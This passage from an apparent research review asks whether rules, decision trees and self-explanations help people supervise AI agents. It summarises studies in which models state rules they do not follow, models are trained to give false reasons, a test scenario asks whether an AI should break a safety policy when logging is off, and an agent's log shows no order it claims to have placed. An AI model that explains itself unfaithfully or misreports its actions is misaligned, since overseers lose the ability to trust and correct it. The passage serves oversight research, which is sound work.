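The first term is the share of states to which at least one rule applies, and the second adds up the shares in which each rule gives the wrong action. α is the maximum number of rules. A correct rule for states that no other rule covers therefore adds λ times their share. With the paper's setting of λ = 5, the rule for closed doors adds 0.2, the rule for people 0.05 and the rule for fire alarms 0.005. Rare exceptions are lost because their rules add so little, but the formula doesn't show how often this removes a safety rule in practice.

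Engineers can change the order by weighting states by how serious a wrong prediction would be, much as VIPER does. Suppose an error about a person or a fire alarm counts 100 times as much as any other. Multiplying each share by its weight gives 1 for people, 0.1 for fire alarms and 0.09 for blocked paths. The best four-line list now contains these three exceptions and "Otherwise, move". Its fidelity is only 94%, but it includes both safety rules. The people who set the weights also decide which rules the supervisor sees. With a weight of 80 instead of 100, blocked paths would come before fire alarms, so a three-line list would leave out the alarm.

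Rare exceptions are also worth keeping because people may not guess them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it improves a person's decision beyond what the person could do alone. Most nurses would guess that a robot waits at a blocked path, so this rule helps them little. They are less likely to guess what it does during a fire alarm.

It also helps to ask about one action at a time, such as "When do you stop?" The answer fits on one line and still includes the exception for people, however rare they are, but the supervisor has to think to ask the question.

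### What to report beside fidelity

The table below compares the two four-line lists for the more capable robot, one with the most common exceptions and the other with the most serious. In the busy ward, people are nearby in 20% of states, and the other situations keep the same frequencies relative to each other.

| Measure | Most common exceptions | Most costly exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fidelity | 98.9% | 94.0% |
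| Fidelity when the robot stops for a person | 0% | 100% |
| Fidelity when it pulls over for a fire alarm | 0% | 100% |
| Fidelity when it goes to the charger | 100% | 0% |
| Fidelity on a busy ward | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| States covered by "Otherwise, move" | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| Share of those states in which the robot moves | 98.7% | 93.3% |

The first list has higher overall fidelity, but the separate scores show why a nurse would be safer with the second. The coverage of each rule is also useful, because a rule that applies to 85% of states can have many exceptions even when its fidelity is high.

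A report should also include the return the surrogate earns when it controls the agent, at least in simulation. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues set a good example by reporting size, error and return for every task. Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure. If a surrogate is only meant to explain the network, a low return is a sign that some of its disagreements with the network reduce performance, but a high return doesn't make up for wrong predictions of the network's actions.

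Measuring a surrogate's accuracy in rare states requires enough examples of them. If a surrogate agrees with the robot in all 30 logged states with a person near, its error rate in such states could still be nearly 10%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. With 300 independent cases and no errors, the limit falls to about 1%. If a person is near in one state out of 100, an ordinary log would need about 30,000 states to include 300 such cases, so engineers may have to stage these encounters.

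## Can rules explain agents built on language models?

The delivery robot has a few sensors and three actions, so engineers can list its predicates and count how often a rule gives the right action. Suppose the hospital also has an agent built on a language model, which reads messages from the wards and orders supplies. The messages are open text, so nobody can list every predicate that might affect a decision. The actions are also open-ended, since the agent can write a reply or make a tool call, a command that other software carries out, such as an order for gloves. Before engineers can measure fidelity, they have to decide whether ordering 40 pairs of gloves is the same action as ordering 50.

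The agent may also respond differently to the same message. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of themselves, argues that a single run therefore can't definitively show whether such an explanation is faithful.

A supervisor can, however, ask an agent built on a language model for its rule. Asking takes seconds and needs no log or list of predicates. The agent might answer that it orders gloves whenever less than a week's supply is left, but nothing ensures that this rule affects its orders. The supervisor also has no decision tree to compare the answer with, as a reader does when a language model turns a tree's route into prose.

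### Stated rules and followed rules

One way to test a stated rule is to give the model a rule, have it repeat the rule, and check whether its decision follows. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, did this with poker. Before each move, the agent wrote down its equity (roughly its chance of winning), the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The pot odds are the cost of staying in, divided by the pot including that payment. If staying in costs 10 chips and the pot holds 15, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.4. The rule was:

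- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
- Otherwise, call.

In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, and repeated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, but the model called because it considered its hand marginal. Wang found such contradictions in 218 of 1,928 decisions, or 11%. They accounted for 33% of the errors that Wang could classify. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the figures were 3% of decisions and 8% of errors. The true rates may be higher, because Wang looked for contradictions only among decisions that differed from a reference strategy.

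Haiku was too cautious in all but one of the 218 decisions that contradicted the rule, so someone who knew only the rule would expect the agent to raise more often than it does. In a further test, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut contradictions from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

The step from decision to action was much more reliable. Haiku's action differed from the decision it had just written in 0.7% of cases, and DeepSeek's in 1.4%. A supervisor who approves each action can therefore mostly rely on the stated decision, but the stated rule is a weaker guide to what the agent will decide next.

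Wang supplied the rule, but a model can also state its own, which researchers can then compare with its choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a method for inferring how a model weighs different errors from its decisions, then prompting it to state its weights. Suppose a model that selects patients for further tests states that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. It should then select everyone whose chance of being ill is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If it selects only those above 25%, its choices imply that a missed illness is only three times as bad. The inferred weights are a surrogate, and the paper scores them by how many of the model's decisions they reproduce.

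### Pando's hidden decision trees

Nobody knows the true rule in an ordinary language model, so in *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained models on decision trees they had generated themselves. Each model receives ten named fields and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car. In one scenario, the fields describe an AI system's situation, including whether logging is on, and the question is whether to violate a safety policy. The trees have depths of 1 to 4. A tree of depth 3, for example, uses three of the ten fields and tests all three on every path.

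The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples for each tree. They kept only models that were right in more than 95% of validation cases. Twenty models for each combination of four depths, three scenarios and three types of reasons made 720 in total. The types of reasons were:

- **True:** the model adds a reason from its own tree, such as "yes, because logging is off".
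- **Absent:** training includes only the answers.
- **False:** the model confidently gives reasons from a second tree that has no fields in common with the first.

An auditor then sees ten of a model's decisions and predicts its answers to 90 other cases. The auditor consists of two language models, GPT-5.1 to write down a rule and GPT-4.1 to apply it. It may also receive one of the following:

- **The model's reason:** the researchers start its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.
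- **Gradients:** these estimate how strongly each field pushes the answer towards yes or no. Relevance patching (RelP) is a refined method of this type.
- **Logit lens:** this translates activity in the model's middle layers into words.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** these split the activity into features, each with a short description.
- **Circuit tracing:** this follows the influence of features on one another and on the answer.

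The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The figures by depth are for models trained without reasons, and the last three columns are averages over all depths.

| Extra information | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Reasons absent | Reasons true | Reasons false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's reason | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
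| RelP | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 94.6 | 82.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool when the reasons were true, but slightly worse than using the ten decisions alone when they were false. Gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points when the reasons were absent or false. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

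A simple program with no access to the model's internals did almost as well as RelP, scoring 78.5% compared with 78.7% on models with false reasons. The program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and took a majority vote among them. It had the advantage of assuming that the hidden rule was a tree.

Tree depth mattered far more than the choice of tool. A tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so ten decisions leave at least six without an example. At this depth, all the methods in the table scored about 57% to 61%, hardly better than always predicting the model's more common answer.

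RelP was more useful for identifying which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues scored the auditor's rules on this from 0 to 100, deducting points for missing and wrong fields. At depth 4, the score was 57 with RelP and 34 with the ten decisions alone. For the robot that stops because the corridor lights are on, this kind of clue could direct an engineer to the lights even if the exact rule remained unknown.

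The other tools seem to measure the wrong thing. Whether a field was in the tree accounted for about 55% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depended mainly on which field was being scored. The researchers also had an AI agent try to improve the auditor. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, the agent's best version was only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than RelP.

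Zhong and colleagues used decision trees because this gave them a known correct answer, and they don't claim that real language models store their policies this way. The fields also had clear labels, and when the models gave true reasons, it was because the researchers had trained them to. An agent that reads ward messages has no such fields, and its behaviour may not fit any small tree. Most of the tools failed even in the study's simple setting, so they will probably do worse in a real audit.

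### Can others predict a model from its explanations?

Models can also give useful reasons without training on a hidden tree. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

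$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

where A is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they close a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction. Across the 18 models, they raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and closed 11% to 37% of the gap. A model's own explanations also closed slightly more of the gap than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders can't get from their answers.

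However, for 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. The men died in both cases, so GPT-5.2 can't have based its decisions on the principle it stated.

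People seem to gain much less than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and had them predict its answers to modified versions. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A supervisor in their position would become much more confident with little gain in accuracy.

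Language models that made the same kind of prediction gained much more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

Participants' written comments suggest that they did best when the explanation contained a criterion that also applied to the new question, which is close to having a rule. A plausible detail could also mislead them. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, inferred from it that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

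Researchers often use language models in place of human readers because they are cheaper. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that these models can score well without using the explanations. In the study, language models predicted the output of text classifiers, including one that identifies people's occupations from biographies. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct occupation would score 50%. Yet with only the task description and the category names, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed relatively few of their predictions.

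Hiding the category names causes a different problem. If the categories are labeled only "Class 0" and "Class 1", an explanation can score well by revealing that Class 0 means "surgeon". An explanation that did only this beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier decides. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control, using several language models as readers, and testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

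Mayne and colleagues avoid part of this problem by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without explanations, which removes what it could get right by solving the task directly. But the predictors they tested were models, and Hong and Roth's study suggests that people would show smaller gains.

### Rules from an agent's log

An agent that works through a long task leaves a log of its tool calls and their results. Engineers could summarise this log much as Hayes and Shah summarised a robot's, but they lack a list of predicates. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, have a language model invent one:

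1. Run the agent 20 times on the same task.
2. Have a language model sort the actions and results into categories, such as "useful file found", and merge categories that mean the same.
3. Have it label every step in the logs with these categories.
4. Merge points in the logs that tend to have similar continuations, and count how often each leads to each of the others.

The output is a Markov chain, a graph of states with a probability on each arrow. The researchers tested the method on an agent that looks for security weaknesses in 12 practice systems. They cut one graph from 57 states to 7 by keeping only routes to success and removing loops. They reduced another from 41 states to 7 by merging groups of states, but this hid an important step in a group made up mainly of exploration.

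These graphs describe the agent, but the language model makes the decisions. Because the graphs keep only the successful routes, they also leave out how the agent fails, which may be what a supervisor most needs to see. The researchers have not yet tested whether users understand the graphs.

The graph can also guide decisions. The researchers used it to suggest one action at a time to a smaller language model, which then wrote the command. This raised the smaller model's success rate from 1.7% to 38.3%. The supervisor could read the suggestions, but the smaller model did not have to follow them.

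*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that reports on a single run. The report divides the user's request into requirements and separates what the agent appears to have committed to from what the log establishes. If the hospital's agent says it has ordered gloves, the report could show that the log contains no order. This helps catch false claims but doesn't provide a rule for predicting the next run.

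### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also write rules that then control the agent. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes several such systems, including Code as Policies from 2023, which generates Python programs for robots. A language model also helped write the rule list that picks skills in Emunds and colleagues' Seaquest agent. In these systems, the written program makes the decisions, at least in its own layer.

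*ADRD* (2025) applies the idea to driving, with decision trees written as Python code. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a language model writes programs that play multi-player games and revises each one until it wins more than 60% of its games against earlier programs. The system also generates explanations of the programs, but only the code determines the agent's moves. Like the beer robot's refusal message, the explanations could be wrong.

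*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses two trees in the cooking game Overcooked. One predicts what the human partner will do, and the other chooses the agent's action. After each round of play, a language model uses a summary of what happened to improve the branches that caused problems. The system's average reward was 35.4% higher than the average for the comparison methods, and it needed 77.7% fewer calls to a language model.

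A tree can also take over from a language model gradually. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) simulate a warehouse robot that sometimes gets stuck, for example behind pallets missing from its map. Every two seconds, the system decides whether to intervene, for instance by planning a new route, waiting or calling a human. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna makes this decision from a status report. Its answers become rules in a tree, and the tree starts using a rule once the language model has confirmed it in two separate runs. After 200 practice layouts, the researchers turn the language model off.

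The tree was tested on 20 new layouts in which the robot always failed without help. A correct outcome meant reaching the goal, or calling a human if there was no way through. The tree got 18.3 right on average over three training runs, compared with 16.3 for the language model and 18 for hand-written rules. On 100 further layouts, the tree averaged 94.7 correct and the hand-written rules got 95.

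One early rule made the robot wait whenever a moving pedestrian was on its route. It seemed to work because pedestrians usually walked on and the robot then continued. The system tested the rule by replaying each run in simulation without the wait. Ten waits proved unnecessary or harmful and none proved necessary, so the system retired the rule. Trees trained without these replays kept the rule, and the robot sometimes waited until time ran out for an obstacle that never moved. In two runs of a separate experiment with repeated layouts, the tree relearned a retired rule from the language model.

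Once the language model is off, the agent decides by the tree's rules, although a separate controller still steers. The tree replaces the language model but doesn't faithfully explain it, since the two get different results. Ceder and colleagues also chose the tree's 13 features by hand for this task, so their method wouldn't solve the problem of finding predicates in ward messages.

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) addresses that problem by using plain-language questions as the tests in a tree. A separate model, called the judge, answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unknown". In one example, an online shop bans products that promise to make people taller but exempts claims about children's development. The tree missed a banned product. The product's route through the tree showed that the judge had answered "yes" to the question about children, with a probability of 51%, although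 the text didn't mention children. A reviewer can correct that answer and run the tree again.

On 8,276 test cases about applying written rules, the tree was right 67.7% of the time and used an average of three questions per case. The same judge was right 68.2% of the time when it gave the final answer directly, so using the tree barely reduced accuracy. The path shown through the tree determines the final answer, but each answer along that path comes from a black box.

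The tree's meaning therefore depends on the judge. A tree built for one judge was right only 47.9% of the time with another. On the same 5,243 cases, the first judge answered "yes" to one question 199 times and never answered "unknown". The second answered "yes" 2,156 times and "unknown" 1,244 times. If a hospital used such a tree, replacing the judge could change the agent's decisions even if the supervisor's approved questions stayed the same.

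## Can people read and check rules and trees correctly?

Even a faithful rule helps only if the supervisor reads it correctly. A nurse might use the delivery robot's rule list in three ways. Applying the rules means finding the action for one known situation, such as a person standing beside a blocked path. Predicting means working out what the robot will do in several new situations. Validating means judging whether the rules guarantee a result, such as the robot never hitting anyone, in every situation that could arise.

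### Applying rules to a case

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how features of a rule set affect its readers. The study used invented rules about aliens' food preferences and medicines, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants saw the rules with some observations about an alien, then chose a suitable recommendation, checked a given one, or decided whether changing one observation would change a recommendation's correctness.

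The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
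| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |

The two changes involving concepts had statistically clear effects in both domains. Lines and output terms had clear effects in only one domain, and repetition had no clear effect in either.

A new concept here is a named combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. For example, an engineer could define "obstructed" as "path blocked OR door closed" and use that word in several of the delivery robot's rules. This makes each rule shorter, but the reader has to look up the definition. In the experiment, people were faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time, so counting lines or conditions would miss much of the effort of reading.

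None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, partly because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and had already excluded people who couldn't do the task. The longest rule sets had only ten lines, plus any definitions, so the experiment doesn't show that people could read a tree with 50 nodes.

The type of question affected accuracy more. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were lower for what-if questions than for questions about choosing a recommendation: about a quarter as high in the medicine domain and a fifth as high in the food domain. A nurse who can look up what the robot does now may therefore still make mistakes about what it would do if the path cleared.

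### Tables, trees, lists and scorecards

Researchers disagree about which format is easiest to read. Lage and colleagues describe Huysmans and colleagues' 2011 experiment on credit scoring, in which people preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them than with other formats. But in Subramanian and colleagues' 1992 study of games, users preferred trees to tables. *RuleMatrix* (2018), a paper on displaying rule lists, also notes that other studies contradict the result favouring tables.

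Rules can also be harder to understand when they must be read in order. In a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from separate rules than from a rule list, where each line depends on the ones before it.

Simplifying a format can also change the policy. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) turns a formula that predicts a financial risk into simpler forms. In one example, high credit use, short employment and low age point to credit-card default. A scorecard gives these conditions 5, 3 and 1 points, respectively, and flags applicants with at least 6 points. A tally counts each condition once and flags applicants who meet at least two. Both flag an applicant with high credit use and short employment. But only the tally flags a young applicant with short employment and low credit use, who meets two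 conditions but scores only 4 points.

Another of their simplified rules replaces a 42-feature formula with a sentence that uses seven features and predicts default when certain amounts are "high" and others "low". The sentence is easy to read but hard to apply, because it gives no thresholds and doesn't cover applicants who meet only some of the conditions. Finance professionals and AI researchers rated the simpler forms as more readable, but the two groups preferred different ones.

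*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports nearly 3,000 judgments of learned rules by 390 people, and argues that models that predict equally well can still differ in how plausible they seem. These judgments don't establish that people read a rule correctly, because people may accept a plausible rule without checking it.

### Predicting new cases from past explanations

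A supervisor who sees only local explanations has to work out the agent's general policy from them. Researchers in the Netherlands tested how well people do this, using a fictitious program that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. Its advice followed simple rules, such as a lower dose for more than 17 minutes of planned exercise and a higher dose for less than six hours of sleep.

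The 45 participants, who did not have diabetes, first saw 18 situations with the program's advice. One group also saw the rule behind each piece of advice, another saw an example of a similar situation, and a third saw no explanation. All then had to predict the advice in 30 new situations and name the factor that decided it.

The group that had seen rules was clearly better at naming the decisive factor, and the type of explanation accounted for about 41% of the variation in these scores. But neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice. People who had seen rules felt more strongly that they understood the program than people without explanations did, but the correlation between this feeling and correct predictions was almost exactly zero.

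The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since people without explanations already named the decisive factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Participants also never saw the complete set of rules, and a nurse who can consult the robot's whole rule list has an easier task than one who has to reconstruct it from 18 separate explanations.

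In a second experiment, another 45 people chose the dose themselves while seeing the advice, which was wrong in a third of cases. Participants given rules or examples followed the advice more often than those given no explanations, whether or not it was right, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

### Judging whether rules guarantee a safe outcome

Validation is harder because one bad case is enough to make a set of rules unsafe. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested it with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually"). For the delivery robot, a specification in this logic could be

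$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,\neg\text{collision}\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\text{at ward}.$$

It requires the robot to avoid collisions for 30 steps and to reach the ward at some point during them. Without the first part, the robot could still take a safe route, but it could also take one that hits somebody. A specification φ is therefore valid only if every route τ that satisfies it leads to the desired result:

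$$\forall\tau:\ (\tau\models\varphi)\Rightarrow\text{success}(\tau).$$

At least one route must also satisfy the specification, because otherwise the robot has no permitted plan at all.

In the experiment, a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without meeting any red players, who never moved. The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers and from research groups that work with formal logic. After some instruction and practice, each participant judged whether each of 30 specifications was valid, allowed blue to lose, or could not be satisfied by any plan. The specifications were written as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

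Participants were right 45% of the time on average (standard deviation 20 percentage points), compared with 33% for random guessing. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification significantly affected accuracy. People preferred the English text but were not significantly more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. The specifications were also fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

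Participants tended to accept specifications whether or not they were valid. They were right more often than wrong when a specification was valid (by 0.82 standard deviations), but wrong more often than right when it allowed blue to lose (by 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For a supervisor, accepting an invalid specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because it means approving an unsafe agent.

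Participants were also only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by 0.09 standard deviations. People more familiar with formal logic scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 participants most familiar with it were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with claims about interpretability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited supporting research from the social sciences, but none used it to design their methods, and none tested the claim on people.

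### Drawing routes before answering

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would check a specification better if they had to explore it first. To win, a blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Before answering, two of the three groups had to draw routes that the specification allowed, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". One of these groups also had a program that rejected routes the specification didn't allow.

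| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences between the groups were not significant. The study had 55 participants, but the researchers left out eight who gave up and four who thought aloud. Each group was therefore small, and the study could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points.

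The 65% is not directly comparable with the 45% in the earlier study, because participants now had only two possible answers and guessing would give 50%. One rough adjustment is to calculate how far people got from guessing to a perfect score:

$$\frac{0.45-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx 0.18,\qquad \frac{0.65-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.30.$$

Both results are much too low to justify approving a real robot. The tendency to accept invalid specifications did not reappear, perhaps because the new task made people think about losing routes. People were again about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

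The routes people drew also revealed flaws in their reasoning. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. People who correctly rejected an invalid specification were less likely to have drawn a route it allowed than people who wrongly accepted one. Some participants therefore reached the right answer by drawing a losing route that the specification ruled out.

Other participants found a better approach. One imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and checked whether the specification allowed this. Bastani and colleagues took the same approach when they used Z3 to look for ways their Pong-playing tree could lose.

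### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic, which has similar operators but no numerical time limits. They first surveyed 90 students to find likely misconceptions, then tested for these in two later classes and among 29 researchers who had worked with the logic before. The table gives error rates for three tasks. The rates for judging a single run include only errors that match a known misconception, so the true rates may be higher.

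| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether one run satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula from an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The next table shows four common misreadings, with examples adapted to the delivery robot.

| Formula in words | How people misread it | What it means |
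|---|---|---|
| Wait until the path is clear | The path may stay blocked forever | The path must clear at some point |
| Wait until the path is clear | Waiting must end when the path clears | Waiting may continue |
| If a person is near, stop one step later | This applies at all times | This applies only at the start |
| Always: if the light is on, it is off one step later and on again after two | The light blinks forever | The light may also never come on |

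About half of the 57 students made the mistake in the first row, and so did some of the researchers. These misreadings are often reasonable interpretations of the English words. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon relates errors in writing formulas to the extra meaning that sentences carry in everyday language. For instance, "wait until the path is clear" usually suggests that the waiting then stops. Translating a formula into English can therefore replace an unfamiliar symbol with a familiar word that readers misunderstand.

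### Are short rules without time easier?

The delivery robot's rules contain no "until" or "always", so these misreadings mostly don't apply. Plain logic also seems to cause fewer problems. In 427 translations into English, Greenman and colleagues found no mistakes caused by misusing a connective such as "if" or "and", although they think other questions would have produced some. But Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students on a course in formal specification interpreted only 79% of logical implications correctly.

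When rules are short, a supervisor can sometimes check every case. The delivery robot's four-row table is enough to confirm that the robot never moves when a person is near. With many more predicates, only a program could check every case.

Safety, however, usually depends on what happens over time, even when the rules don't mention time. If "near" means within a metre and the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, it can follow every rule and still hit someone. To validate the rules, a supervisor has to combine them with facts about the robot and the corridor, and imagine how each action leads to the next situation. This resembles the task in which Siu's participants did badly, although neither experiment tested short if-then rules. The results are therefore a reason for caution about approving an agent by reading its rules, but not evidence that people can't look up an action in them.

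### Better displays and questions

One remedy is for a program to search for failures and show them to the supervisor. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically generating routes that only just satisfy a specification, since these are likely to include the cases people overlook. The supervisor would then judge individual routes, which is easier than imagining all of them. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (2026) proposes diagrams of the evidence that a system satisfies or violates a property, but acknowledges that these help people only with small models.

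The program needs a formal definition of failure before it can search for failures, and people made more errors writing formulas than on any other task. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an interface in which laypeople build questions about an agent from drop-down menus instead of writing temporal logic. A language model can also write the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found the models' accompanying explanations helpful, but recommends that non-experts also check each formula on a timeline.

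Another approach is to infer the formula from a person's judgments. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user accepts a run in which a robot picks something up and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen at once. The program finds formulas that fit these answers, then asks about a run that satisfies some of them but not others. Each answer rules out more candidates, and the user never reads a formula. The lower error rates Greenman found for single runs suggest that asking about runs is sensible, but Greenman's participants compared a run with a formula rather than with their own intentions.

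Training might help people who have to read formulas. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutoring program built around the known misreadings that adapts its exercises to each learner.

Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, so that they can't simply accept the one they are shown. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) provides some support from a related task, in which people answer questions so that a system can identify the program they want. Participants answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than questions that asked for a program's output, by 52% for image editing and 60% for image search, though they took slightly longer. But these participants were choosing a program that did what they wanted, whereas a supervisor who compares several safety rules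 may find that all of them allow the same accident.

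## Do these explanations help a supervisor?

A nurse who understands the delivery robot's rules may still supervise it badly, for example by studying the rules while the robot rolls towards a patient. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to have people work with an agent and measure the results.

Studies of these explanations mostly measure five outcomes. Situation awareness has the three levels described earlier: perception, comprehension and projection. Team performance is how well the person and the agent do the task together. Workload is how demanding the person finds the task, and trust is how far the person feels able to rely on the agent. Both are usually measured with questionnaires. The fifth outcome is how many of the agent's errors the person catches. This matters most for a supervisor, because agents need supervision mainly because they make errors.

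Researchers need to count how often supervisors reject the agent's correct decisions, as well as how often they catch its errors. A supervisor who rejects everything the agent does will catch every error but make the agent useless.

### A status line or a tree in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* describes two experiments in Minecraft, a building game. The agent collects materials and makes parts for a house, but only the person can build it. The agent runs on two handwritten decision trees, each with a depth of two. One infers what the person is doing, and the other uses this to choose the agent's next action. These trees are native rules, so displaying them shows faithfully how the agent decides.

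In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes each. One episode had no explanation, one had a status line with the trees' current output, and one showed both trees with the current route highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted the game with multiple-choice questions about each level of situation awareness.

The explanations made no clear difference to perception, probably because viewers could already see both players' screens. Both the status line and the trees improved comprehension, but only the trees clearly improved projection compared with no explanation. A tree with four leaves can therefore help people predict what an agent will do while it acts, at least when they have nothing else to do.

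In the second experiment, 30 people who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours had to build the house with the agent as quickly as possible. They first built it alone, and the researchers used their solo times to divide them into 13 novices and 17 experts.

Novices finished faster with the status line than with no explanation or with the trees, which gave them no clear benefit. Experts were slower with an explanation than without one, and slower with both trees on the screen than with only the tree that chose the agent's actions. The researchers suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative agent, so the display took up their attention and gave them little information.

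These groups are small, and the researchers chose the division only after seeing two clusters in the data. The experiment measured building time, workload and trust, but the researchers planted no errors in the agent's behavior. An expert who builds more slowly while reading a tree might still notice a fault sooner.

### Editing the agent's tree in Overcooked

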